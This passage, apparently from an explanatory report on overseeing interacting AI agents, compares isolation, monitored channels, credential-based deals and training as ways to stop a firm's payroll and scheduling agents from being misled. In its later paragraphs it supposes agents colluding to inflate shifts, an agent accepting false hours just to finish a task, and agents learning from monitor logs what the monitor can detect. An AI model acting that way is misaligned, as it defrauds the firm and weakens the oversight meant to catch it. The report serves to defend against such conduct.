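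| Monitored channels | Payroll queries scheduling, scheduling queries the agency, and any agent can pass a blocked task to a person | Sender, recipient and content of every message | Contact outside the official channel |
| Bounded economy | Scheduling deals with any agency agent that has valid credentials, up to a spending limit | Identity, credentials, terms and outcome of each deal | Deals with unregistered or excluded agents |
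| Training alone | Any contact that the agent judges proper | Its refusals and its reports about other agents | Nothing outside the model, since the agent has to decline improper contact itself |

Under strict isolation, there is no folder through which the agency's agent could slip false hours into payroll, but the worker isn't paid until a clerk steps in. With monitored channels, payroll asks scheduling about the hours, and a person takes over if scheduling can't get them. In the bounded economy, a credential can prove that the hours came from the agency but not that they are correct. With training alone, payroll might refuse the file, or it might accept it to finish the task.

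The firm can combine parts of all four. It could remove the shared folder, allow a fixed query through the broker, require a signed identity from the agency's agent and let payroll hand the case to a person. Training would then be a backup in case one of these measures failed.

Some parts conflict, however. If the scheduling agent and the agency's agent agree to inflate the number of shifts, a payroll agent that sees only hours and salaries probably won't notice, and so won't report them. The firm could give a separate monitor read-only access to the bookings, the shift plan and the payments.

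Isolation also favours short-lived agents, but reputation needs a lasting record. Reid and colleagues suggest giving each task a separate context and shutting down forgotten helpers after a time limit. The firm could still build a reputation by attaching the record to itself or to a version of its scheduling agent, and giving each copy a temporary identity linked to that record.

The conflict between monitoring and training is harder to resolve. Developers need examples of collusion to train agents against it, and logs of monitored channels are an obvious source. But training on those logs may teach agents what the monitor can detect. A developer could train agents on some kinds of collusion and keep others for testing, but the agents would then learn nothing from the test examples.
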